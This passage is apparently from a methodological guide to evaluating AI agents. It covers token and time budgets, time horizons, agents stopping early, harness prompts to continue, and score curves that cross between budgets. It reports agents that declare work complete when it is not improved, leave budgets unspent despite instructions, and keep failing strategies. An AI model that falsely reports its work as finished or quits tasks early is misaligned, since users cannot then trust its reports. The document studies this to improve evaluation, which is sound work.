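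The link between expert hours and tokens is too loose to convert hours into a budget. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Those figures rise faster than the measured relationship. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The rate also varies between tasks. Agents used at least 30 million tokens on The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, or at least 1.5 million per hour of expert time. Claude Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million for tasks of 8 hours or more, or at most about 300,000 per hour.

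Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship is markedly irregular for tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. An evaluator can use human time to identify the tasks that a cap is most likely to cut off, then use trial runs to set larger budgets for them.

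Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for spending more tokens. The first is that a larger task contains more work. While agents work efficiently, their cost stays a constant fraction of what a person would cost, so an evaluator should raise the budget in proportion to the task's length. The second is that past a certain length, returns level off and agents need more and more tokens for each further improvement, so a proportional increase will not be enough.

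Results on individual tasks help explain why overall score curves rise smoothly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. Success on that task is therefore rare below a certain budget and climbs over a fairly narrow range. These ranges differ between tasks, so the average rises gradually even though a given increase may not help every task.

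### How the cap changes time horizons and their trend

A time horizon depends heavily on whether an agent can complete the longest tasks, so it is sensitive to the token budget. AISI estimates that raising the budget from its usual 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the strongest models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

If the models had failed only because they ran out of tokens, the 20-fold increase in budget would have lengthened the horizon 20-fold with an exponent of 1.0, or about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.7. The estimated horizon grew only sevenfold, so the models must also have failed long tasks for other reasons. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. The longest task in the set AISI described took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more, so the estimate extends beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

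The cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI reports that, for models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Reporting on these findings, the technology news site The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months covers a longer period, so it isn't directly comparable with either. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the choice of budget seems to matter more than the choice of models.

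The trend is steeper at the higher budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks older models could not, and by solving them more reliably. Token savings were smaller and less consistent. The newly solved tasks tended to be harder, and evaluations with a low token cap miss many of those successes.

Shorter runs can show that one model generation is better than another. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations apart from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a model will be able to complete, so short runs are a poor substitute for measuring what an agent can do at its limit.

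### When extra tokens stop helping

In some studies, longer runs barely raise scores or even lower them. Li and colleagues combined 496 search, programming, reasoning and tool-use tasks and tested five models at increasing budgets. The agent started from the beginning at each budget, and if it tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to continue. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, but in some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start.

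Answers on individual tasks changed from right to wrong and back as the budget grew. Li and colleagues explain that agents lost correct answers as the conversation became longer, and that a fresh run could take a different path by chance. McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best answer so far, so their curves cannot show either kind of loss. Part of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from the scoring.

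The studies also tested different things. Li and colleagues measured context length, which reached 128,000 tokens in their search example. If the context grows steadily, as in this section's first calculation, that may correspond to only about 2 million tokens in total. Their harness also forced agents to continue, whereas a higher cap only allows them to. An agent that has already finished correctly gains nothing from being told to keep working, so forced continuation probably exaggerates the harm from a large budget. Still, their result can't be dismissed as a product of long contexts, because two of the models showed a similar pattern when they summarised their earlier work or received advice from GPT-5.

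Splitting a token budget across several fresh attempts can work better than spending it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Using ten runs raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. Achieving these scores in practice would require someone to pick out the successful run. When Li and colleagues asked agents to choose among their own attempts, the agents' choices were correct less often than the best available attempts.

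*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) measured when restarting becomes worthwhile. The researchers gave four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly. They rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If attempts are independent, the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points.

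That gives a standard for judging a long run. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets they were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so the extra tokens would have been better used on fresh attempts. When Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions on one packing problem, the result was 264 points better than one long session (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and 355 points better than ten short ones.

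MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off as the budget increases in every period of model releases it examines, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. A cap that was generous for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's. An evaluator who keeps the old cap for comparison should also run the newest models at a higher one.

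## Agents that settle on an answer too early

In most harnesses, the agent chooses when to stop, so a generous budget does not guarantee a full attempt. The score depends on how long the agent chose to work as well as how well it worked. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Long-Horizon Scaling* using AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agents ended 66% of the 665 runs, typically after using about a third of their time. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit.

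Both benchmarks keep a run's best score, so a run that has ended gains nothing more. At any moment,

average gain rate = share of runs still working × gain rate of those runs.

In AutoLab, the average gain rate fell from 79.7 points per full budget in the early part of the budget (10% to 35%) to 9.1 in the late part (60% to 100%). Over the same span, the share of runs still working fell from 81% to 44%. Runs ending early account for 28% of the slowdown, measured on a log scale so that the effects of fewer working runs and slower gains per working run add up.

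The table shows how much this affects a ranking. Gains exclude the first 5% of the budget, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per budget allotted | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
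| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

The last column makes models that stop early look better, because progress is fastest at the start. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still ranked first and third, so their low scores came largely from stopping early.

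### Submitting before testing the alternatives

An agent can submit an answer that fits what it has seen without checking whether other answers would fit too. Alderete and colleagues' bare agent did this when it named all five objects as blickets without removing any to see whether the machine stayed lit. An early answer is not always careless, though, since the agent's answer in the exactly-N trap fitted all its evidence.

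Agents can also settle too early in projects lasting days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and six days, including a one-day extension. The agent working on a question about the personas of language models planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After five hours, with some basic positive results from the first method, it dropped the other two. The reviewer later rejected the agent's paper, partly because the choice of data and experiments seemed arbitrary.

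Agents may settle early partly because they look for evidence that agrees with them. In the number task from Jhaveri and colleagues, suppose an agent learns that 2, 4, 6 fits the hidden rule and guesses "even numbers rising by two". If the true rule is any rising sequence, testing 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes" without exposing the mistake. A disconfirming test such as 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a "yes" and so prove the guess wrong. The eleven models each ran between one and seven disconfirming tests for every ten confirming ones. Models that ran a larger share of disconfirming tests tended to solve more tasks.

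Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the instruction is to pick a property of the last test and try the opposite. In Dual-Goal, it is to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, and two neutral labels replace the answers "yes" and "no". The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for each model.

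| Models | No intervention | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a reasoning mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this matches only the results for the reasoning models. For models without reasoning, one instruction helped a little and the other lowered performance. Similarly, on the blicket task, Think-in-Opposites raised the average of five reasoning models from 52% to 62% but left four models without reasoning at about 44%.

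These experiments do not measure early stopping, because every episode ran for 45 turns and a correct guess at any point counted, so agents were not penalized for submitting too early. A confirming test can also be useful, since it can disprove a guess that is broader than the true rule. However, the results show that some agents would gain little from extra steps unless they also changed what they tested.

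### Keeping an approach after the evidence has turned

An agent can also keep working without changing its strategy. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to do better on a chosen benchmark. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 of these agent runs and counted a change of strategy when an agent switched its training algorithm, source of data or training stages. Agents did so in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next (2.1%), and otherwise adjusted details such as the learning rate.

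A low rate of switching is a fault only if the first strategy fails. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, final scores stayed close to zero, yet even the agent that switched most did so in only 10.6% of transitions. Lim and colleagues also gave one agent another agent as an adviser. The advised agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case it wrote the code for a different training method but never ran it.

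To test whether switching would have helped, the researchers copied a run partway through and told the copy to switch to a specific alternative. With the same remaining time, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its choice every time. The researchers used only one run per benchmark and chose the alternatives themselves, so the results show that a better approach was available in those runs but don't establish that agents should generally switch more often.

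Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar failure on their second question, which was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments. It then argued that no such detector could exist and began a paper on that negative result. It never changed this plan, although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline and its AI reviewers kept recommending rejection. The assignment may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure.

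### Declaring a project finished with budget left

Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had again recommended rejection. Seven hours is a small part of six days, so the unspent money is stronger evidence that the agents stopped too early. But they may also have underspent because waiting for experiments to finish takes time and uses few tokens.

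PostTrainBench has clearer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, though they had ten. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Kirgis and colleagues quote a later note on the benchmark's leaderboard, which states that GPT-5.5 needed a prompt to continue each time it stopped early.

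In the AutoLab logs, Zheng and colleagues found that agents tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs. The agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete in 87% of these stops, and it mentioned time in only 3%. These findings suggest that the agents didn't stop because they had run out of useful ideas.

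### What each remedy does to the score

Telling agents their budget is the mildest remedy, but it may not stop them from settling too early. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested knew their budgets, and in AutoLab, agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs. Stating the limit also makes the evaluation a test of how well the agent plans around it.

Requiring a minimum number of steps prevents agents from submitting very early. *Surfer 2* enforces a minimum of 15 steps on OSWorld for this reason, but it doesn't report results without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. A minimum suits tasks that can't be solved in fewer steps. On a shorter task, an agent that has already succeeded must keep clicking and could undo its work. An agent can also fill the required steps with repetition. Kirgis and colleagues similarly barred agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours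 unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough, but the personas agent still settled on its method after five hours.

*Surfer 2* also has a validator, a separate model that examines each proposed answer and sends the agent back to work if it finds a problem. This targets doubtful answers without delaying good ones. But the score then reflects the validator's judgment as well as the agent's, and a poor validator could lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

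Prompts to continue differ in how much help they give the agent. "You have budget left; please continue" only asks the agent to keep working. "Reconsider your approach" also asks it to reflect, which made no difference in Lim and colleagues' tests. Naming an alternative helped, but it supplied the decision that the agent had failed to make, so an evaluator should not credit the gain to the agent. The harness should also send the same prompt after right and wrong answers; otherwise, the agent could infer from the prompt that its answer was wrong.

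Before adding prompts, an evaluator should check what the harness treats as stopping. One agent in *PAST-Bench* finishes when the model makes no more tool calls, while another has a dedicated tool for giving its final response. Under the first rule, a model that pauses to describe its progress could end its episode by accident.

Making an agent keep working may not be enough to produce a good result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that gave the agent a fresh review and restarted it whenever it stopped with budget left. This time the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and it again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

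The harness can use the remaining time to start a fresh attempt instead of asking the agent to continue. Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect by combining recorded runs of the same model on the same task. Compared with a single run, fresh attempts raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE if the harness kept the best result, but lowered it by 7.7 and 8.6 points if the harness kept the last attempt's final result.

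If agents can submit more than once, an early answer need not end the episode. The company Bespoke Labs lets agents submit as often as they like during a 24-hour research benchmark and scores them on a hidden test. Part of any gain may come from having more chances to be right, as with the repeated submissions in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

The scoring rule also determines whether stopping early is a mistake. If the best answer counts, an agent with budget left can't lower its score by continuing, though the run will cost more. If the last answer counts, continuing could replace a good answer with a worse one, so an agent that has checked its work may be right to stop. The evaluator should therefore tell agents which rule applies.

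### Whether these aids measure the harness

When a script has to tell an agent to keep going, part of the score is due to the script, and two agents with different scripts are no longer comparable. Leaving out these aids does not remove the harness's effect on the score, though, since default harnesses already contain rules about when an episode ends. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in its developer's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

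Whether to prompt an agent to continue when it stops early depends on what the score is for. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a project for six days needs it to recognise unfinished work. Deciding when to stop is then part of the ability being tested, and prompting the agent would hide a weakness that this user will meet. Prompting makes sense when an evaluator wants to measure the most a model could do if misused, because an attacker could write a short script that tells the agent to continue. It also makes sense when the score is for programmers who work alongside the agent and can type "continue" themselves.

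Training may also make a habit that now needs a harness part of the model. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the answers each had given under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Both then did better on the blicket task without the prompt, though not as well as with it.

Evaluators can report each agent's score with and without an aid, such as a prompt to continue, using the same aid for every agent. The difference estimates how much the agent's score suffers because it stops when it does. If a leaderboard includes one agent that was prompted to continue and others that were left to stop on their own, their scores aren't comparable, even if a note discloses the prompt.

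### Finding out whether early stops cost points

A good first check is to plot steps used against success, with one point per episode and the budget marked, and look for failures well short of the limit. Averages can hide these failures, and the share of episodes that hit the limit doesn't include them. In *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026), a search agent finished at least 83% of queries within five of its 20 rounds on three benchmarks. Step counts alone aren't enough to determine whether the agent was efficient or hasty.

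The plot can mislead if it mixes tasks or agents. Runs on easy tasks end quickly and succeed, which makes short runs look good. Mixing agents can make long runs look good instead, if the stronger agents also work longer. Rank and colleagues found that longer runs tended to score higher among agents using the same harness, but those agents ran on different models, so this does not prove that more time would have helped.

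Zheng and colleagues controlled for this by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. For each run that ended early, they found others that had a similar score at that point and were still going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. This is better evidence that stopping early lowered scores, but the runs that continued may have had more promising ideas left.

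The most direct test is to have agents that submit early keep working. The evaluator saves each episode at the moment of submission, records the answer, and continues a copy of the episode with a neutral prompt. Suppose an agent submits early in 80 episodes and is right in 48. After continuing, it corrects 10 of its 32 wrong answers but changes 3 of its 48 right answers to wrong ones, which brings its total to 55. With only 13 answers changing between right and wrong, this net gain of 7 could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

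Evaluators can compare continuing a failed run with starting a fresh attempt that gets the same number of extra steps. If fresh attempts rescue as many failures as continuing does, the benefit may come from having a second chance. If only fresh attempts help, the agent can probably solve the task but is stuck on a bad approach. If neither helps, early stopping is probably not what lowers the score, and the evaluator can leave the stopping rule unchanged.

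## When a longer budget changes which agent wins

An agent that settles on an answer early gains little from a longer budget, so a slower agent that keeps working may overtake it. An evaluator who tests at only one budget would miss this.

### A reversal without published scores

Alderete and colleagues tried limits of 75, 100 and 125 steps in the order condition of the blicket task, where A must go on the machine before B. They write that at 125 steps the monitors caused premature convergence, which reversed the monitored agent's advantage. They report this in one sentence, without scores or the number of episodes.

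Their explanation, premature convergence, covers only half of a reversal. Since the published instructions do not mention a limit, an agent that answers by step 100 should do the same under a limit of 125. Premature convergence could explain why the monitored agent gained nothing from the last 25 steps, but the order could reverse only if the bare agent gained from them or one of the agents was lucky.

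The reversal could be due to chance. In a later comparison at 100 steps, the monitored agent solved 30% of episodes and the bare agent 20%, which was not a reliable difference. If these were the true success rates at every limit, the bare agent would still solve more episodes about one time in seven with 30 episodes per agent. Across three limits, the chance of at least one such reversal would be more than one in three.

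The reversal is therefore very weak evidence that the monitors do harm when agents have more steps. The monitored agent had no established advantage before the reversal, and the larger comparison used 100 steps, not the 125 at which the order had reversed. The reversal is still a reason to test agents at several budgets.

### Game-playing agents that fall behind and then overtake

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at two-hour intervals for agents that had 12 hours to write and improve programs that play computer games. Under simple refinement, the agent revised its program in a fixed harness. Under harness editing, a second agent interrupted the first after every three submissions or two hours, reviewed its work, and could change its harness, mostly by adding to its memory. The interruptions counted towards the 12 hours.

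The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on three of the five games, and the average over all five. Each figure is the best score so far, averaged over two runs.

| Game | Method | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon crawler | Refinement | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| | Harness editing | 8.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| NetHack | Refinement | 34.0 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
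| | Harness editing | 25.3 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 49.0 |
| Theme park | Refinement | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| | Harness editing | 27.5 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| All five games | Refinement | 41.0 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| | Harness editing | 32.8 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 49.8 |

On the dungeon crawler, refinement would be ahead in a two-hour test, but harness editing would be ahead in a four-hour test. On NetHack, the lead changes twice. With Claude Opus 4.8, the curves cross only on the theme park game, and harness editing is slightly ahead on average from the second hour. A crossing found with one model may therefore not appear with another.

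The early gaps are hard to interpret. Both methods begin with the same agent in the same harness, and the first interruption comes no later than about two hours in, so any gap at two hours must come from the early interruptions or from luck. On a transport-management game, GPT-5.4 had reached 49.5 under refinement at two hours but only 20.6 under harness editing. With two runs per method, one bad start could explain much of that difference.

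The ten combinations of game and model together give better evidence. Between hours 2 and 12, harness editing gained more than refinement in eight of them, less in one and the same amount in one. If each method were equally likely to gain more, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. However, harness editing gained more in all six cases where it started behind but in only two of the four where it started ahead, so some of its gains may be recovery from unlucky starts. The results are stronger evidence that harness editing improves faster than that it overtakes refinement at any particular hour.

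### Larger limits on 3D and scientific tasks

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use the modelling program Blender to arrange, build or animate 3D scenes to match reference images. The paper reports scores for checkpoints saved at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Over this range, the overall scores of eleven model configurations rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and their order changed. The largest and smallest gains differed by 15.7 points, more than the 11.6 points between first and last place on the main leaderboard.

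Most of the sensitivity to step budget comes from one task, in which the agent works out where the camera was when it took a picture. Scores on this task rose by an average of 51 points between 10 and 150 steps, with gains ranging from 16 to 79. At the leaderboard's limit of 30 steps, the configurations average about 27 out of 100. Since scores cannot be negative, the 51-point average gain means they must average at least 51 at 150 steps, so the leaderboard compares them while many still have a lot to gain. On a task about opening doors and drawers, the extra steps changed scores by only −3 to +6 points.

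More time can also help one agent and hurt another. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a published specialist model and use it on a scientific task. They scored each finished run by how far it raised performance from that of the agent's language model alone towards that of the specialist model. With more time, agents based on all three sizes of Qwen3.5 finished more runs. The average score of the finished runs rose for the largest model but fell for the two smaller ones.

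The effect of time also depended on what the agents knew. When agents received only the task description, more time lowered their scores on a task that used images to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which is how much the universe's expansion has stretched its light. On the three tasks where the specialist was the better model, more time raised both completion and scores when agents also knew how to load and call it. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that without enough information or ability, an agent may use the extra time to continue a poor approach until it has something to submit.

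The scoring could produce the same pattern, because unfinished runs have no score. Suppose 50 of 100 runs finish in 5 minutes and close 90% of the gap on average. In 20 minutes, 90 runs finish and close 80%. The average over finished runs falls, but the average over all runs rises from 45% to 72% if unfinished runs count as zero. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the pattern largely held when they compared only configurations that finished under every budget, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Evaluators should still report both averages, since a different agent could lead on each.

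A longer budget changes the winner only if the lines cross within the range of budgets that matters to the user. Lines with opposite slopes may not cross in that range. If the largest model already leads at 5 minutes, for example, its lead grows with the budget.

### People against agents

The best-known reversal is between agents and people. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts and agents on the same seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly led, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

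Those agents used models from 2024, so the result does not show where current agents would fall behind, if they would at all. The pattern is still instructive, because a person needs time to read unfamiliar code before improving it, while an agent can try its first idea within minutes. A two-hour test therefore mostly rewards the agent's quick start.

An evaluator can also score an agent by its crossing point, the longest budget at which it still does at least as well as people. Unlike a percentage score, this figure has no fixed maximum. But it requires human results at several budgets, which are expensive to collect. The budgets must also be comparable, since an hour of a person's time and an hour of an agent's time can differ greatly in cost.

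### Why the curves cross

Two agents' score curves cross when the agent that starts lower gains faster as the budget grows. Suppose agent A scores 50% at 1 million tokens and gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in budget, while agent B scores 40% and gains 15 points. They meet at 10 million tokens, where both score 55%. Small errors in the measured scores can move this crossing point substantially. If A's lead at 1 million tokens is 8 points instead of 10, the agents meet at about 6 million tokens, and if it is 12 points, they meet at about 16 million.

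Some agents start slowly and then improve quickly because they prepare first. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. When the harness allowed it, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 small programs per game, for example to search for a sequence of moves, and ran them about 130 times in total. Writing a program is worth the effort only if enough of the game remains to use it.

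Whether preparation slows an agent down depends on how the evaluator measures the budget. In these games, the budget was 2,000 moves, and writing or running a program did not count as a move. An agent that prepares this way would start more slowly under a token or time budget. Two agents' performance curves could therefore cross when plotted against tokens but not against moves.

An agent's score can stop rising with a longer budget when the agent commits to a wrong path, and its memory can make this worse. In an ARC-AGI-3 game about matching symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols' size when it could keep only written notes, and it spent 1,320 moves on the second level trying combinations without success. Its notes listed the combinations it had ruled out but not the error behind them. When the same model could write programs, it extracted the symbols exactly and solved the level in 32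 moves. Wang and colleagues chose this game because the two setups gave such different results. On another game, notes alone worked better, and the model scored 31.8 with them and 5.5 when it could also write programs.

Errors can also accumulate over a long run. Suppose a fast agent has a 1% chance per step of damaging its work without noticing, and a slower agent has a 0.2% chance. After 50 steps, the fast agent's work is still intact in 61% of runs and the slow agent's in 90%. After 150 steps, the figures are 22% and 74%. The fast agent may therefore win a short test by finishing more of the task but lose a long one because it has damaged more of its work. This affects the score only if the evaluation scores the final state rather than the best state reached during the run.

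Agents differ in how much of their budget they use. In SceneActBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps on average, whereas Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which ranked first, used 34%. Raising the limit favours agents that use most of their steps, if they can use the extra steps well.

### Telling a crossing from noise

To find out whether the budget changes the comparison, an evaluator should test whether one agent's lead over the other changes between budgets. In an invented example, two agents each run 50 episodes at each of two budgets.

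| | Short budget | Long budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30/50 (60%) | 32/50 (64%) | 4 points |
| Agent B | 22/50 (44%) | 38/50 (76%) | 32 points |
| A's lead | +16 points | −12 points | −28 points |

The variance of each success rate is about p(1 − p)/n, where *n* is the number of episodes. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives the standard error of the change in A's lead:

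√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 50] ≈ 0.134.

The 28-point change is about 2.1 standard errors (p ≈ 0.04), which is reasonable evidence that B gains more from the longer budget. Statisticians call this an interaction between agent and budget.

To claim that the winner changes with the budget, an evaluator needs good evidence that A is better at the short budget and that B is better at the long one. An interaction shows only that the gap between the agents depends on the budget. Here, A's lead at the short budget has p ≈ 0.10 and B's lead at the long budget has p ≈ 0.19, so the agents could be equally good at the short budget, with B pulling ahead later. With 200 episodes per agent at each budget and the same success rates, the p-values would be about 0.001 and 0.008.

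A lead that is significant at one budget but not at another does not establish that the budget affects the size of the lead (an interaction), let alone which agent wins. In the changed-rule condition of the blicket task, the monitored agent's lead was significant at 75 steps (p ≈ 0.02) but not at 50, yet the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.29).

Whether a longer budget helps one agent more than another also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or odds. An agent that improves from 50% to 67% roughly doubles its odds of success, and so does one that improves from 90% to 95%, though the first gains 17 points and the second gains 5. Unequal point gains may therefore mean only that one agent started closer to 100%. A change in which agent wins shows up on both scales, because the agent with the higher success rate also has the higher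 odds.

Some published lead changes are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted how many of Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved in at least one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 90.4% using refinement and 89.9% using harness editing. With ten, it solved 93.1% using refinement and 94.4% using harness editing. One task is worth 1.1 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues treat the gaps as run-to-run variation.

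Agent evaluations need repeated runs because results vary so much between them. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times, and 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variation in scores. They estimate that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

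If every point on a curve comes from the same runs, the evaluator should calculate each run's gain between the two budgets and compare the agents' gains. The points are not separate evidence, because one lucky submission raises the best score at every later budget. Two runs per agent are too few for this comparison. Four gains can be assigned to two agents in six ways, and in two of those, one agent has both of the larger gains, so chance alone would produce that result a third of the time.

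### One long run or a separate run for each budget

Wang and colleagues took all their scores from the same 12-hour runs, and Zhao and colleagues used checkpoints saved during longer runs. Wiedmann and colleagues did separate runs for each time limit. These methods should give the same curve on average unless the agents know the limit and can plan around it.

For example, an agent that knows it has 12 hours might spend the first three building a simulator to test its program, so at two hours it has no program to score. If it had known it had only two hours, it might have submitted a simple program. Its two-hour score in the long run therefore understates what it can do in two hours, and its curve may cross another agent's only because it planned for 12 hours.

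Agents do not always manage their time well without help. When Wang and colleagues let a second agent edit the first agent's harness on Terminal-Bench, it often added instructions to produce results early and reminders to submit work after a certain number of turns or amount of time. An agent that receives such reminders would behave differently under a two-hour limit than in the first two hours of a 12-hour run.

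The game benchmark partly addresses the problem by scoring the agent's current files every 30 minutes, so unsubmitted progress also counts. The agent does not see these scores. But they cannot show what the agent would have done with an earlier deadline.

The right method depends on how people will use the agent. If they might interrupt it at any time and take whatever it has produced, scores from one long run are appropriate. If they will give it a deadline, the evaluator should run the agent separately at each budget and tell it the limit.

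Testing an agent separately at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours takes up to 42 hours per repetition, compared with 12 for one long run. Evaluators can save time by using a few long runs to find roughly where the curves cross, then running both agents separately at one budget well below that point and one well above it. The evidence for the crossing should come from these new runs, because the evaluator used the long runs to choose the budgets.

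### Which budget to report

If an evaluation serves a particular use, the main result should come from the budget users will allow, and the evaluator should choose that budget before seeing which agent wins. A company that needs an answer in ten minutes should not choose an agent because it wins after eight hours. If the purpose is to find the most an agent can do, the main result should come from the largest budget.

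If there is no single clear use, the evaluator should give the scores on both sides of the crossing and not name an overall winner. The report should also describe the crossing no more precisely than the data allow. For GPT-5.4 on the dungeon crawler, scores were recorded every two hours, so the report can only place the crossing "between two and four hours", and the same sentence should mention that each method had only two runs.

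When evaluators average scores over several budgets, the winner still depends on which budgets they include. Across all six scores, taken every two hours, GPT-5.4 averages 44.8 with harness editing and 43.7 with refinement. Across only the scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours, a common way to space budgets, it averages 40.9 with harness editing and 42.6 with refinement.

An agent that beats a single long run of its rival may lose to several shorter runs on the same total budget, so the evaluator should make that comparison too before recommending the agent. On Terminal-Bench without access to the tests, a single attempt solved 68.2% of tasks, averaged over three models. Five rounds of editing the harness for each task raised this to 71.8%, while making five independent attempts and letting the model choose among them raised it to 72.3%.

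## What to change when the best agents reach the ceiling

If the best agents score close to the maximum at every budget that matters to users, testing them at another budget will not show which is better. The evaluator can instead set harder tasks, tighten the budget, grade results more finely, or report cost alongside success, each of which reveals a different kind of difference between agents.

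| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Room for stronger agents to score higher | New tasks and graders, longer runs, and a break with earlier scores |
| Tighter budget | Differences in how efficiently agents work | Scores that understate what agents can do |
| Finer score | Differences in quality between runs that pass | A measurable quantity and a good reference solution for each task |
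| Cost as a second measure | Differences in money, tokens or time between equally successful agents | No single ranking, and figures that change with prices |

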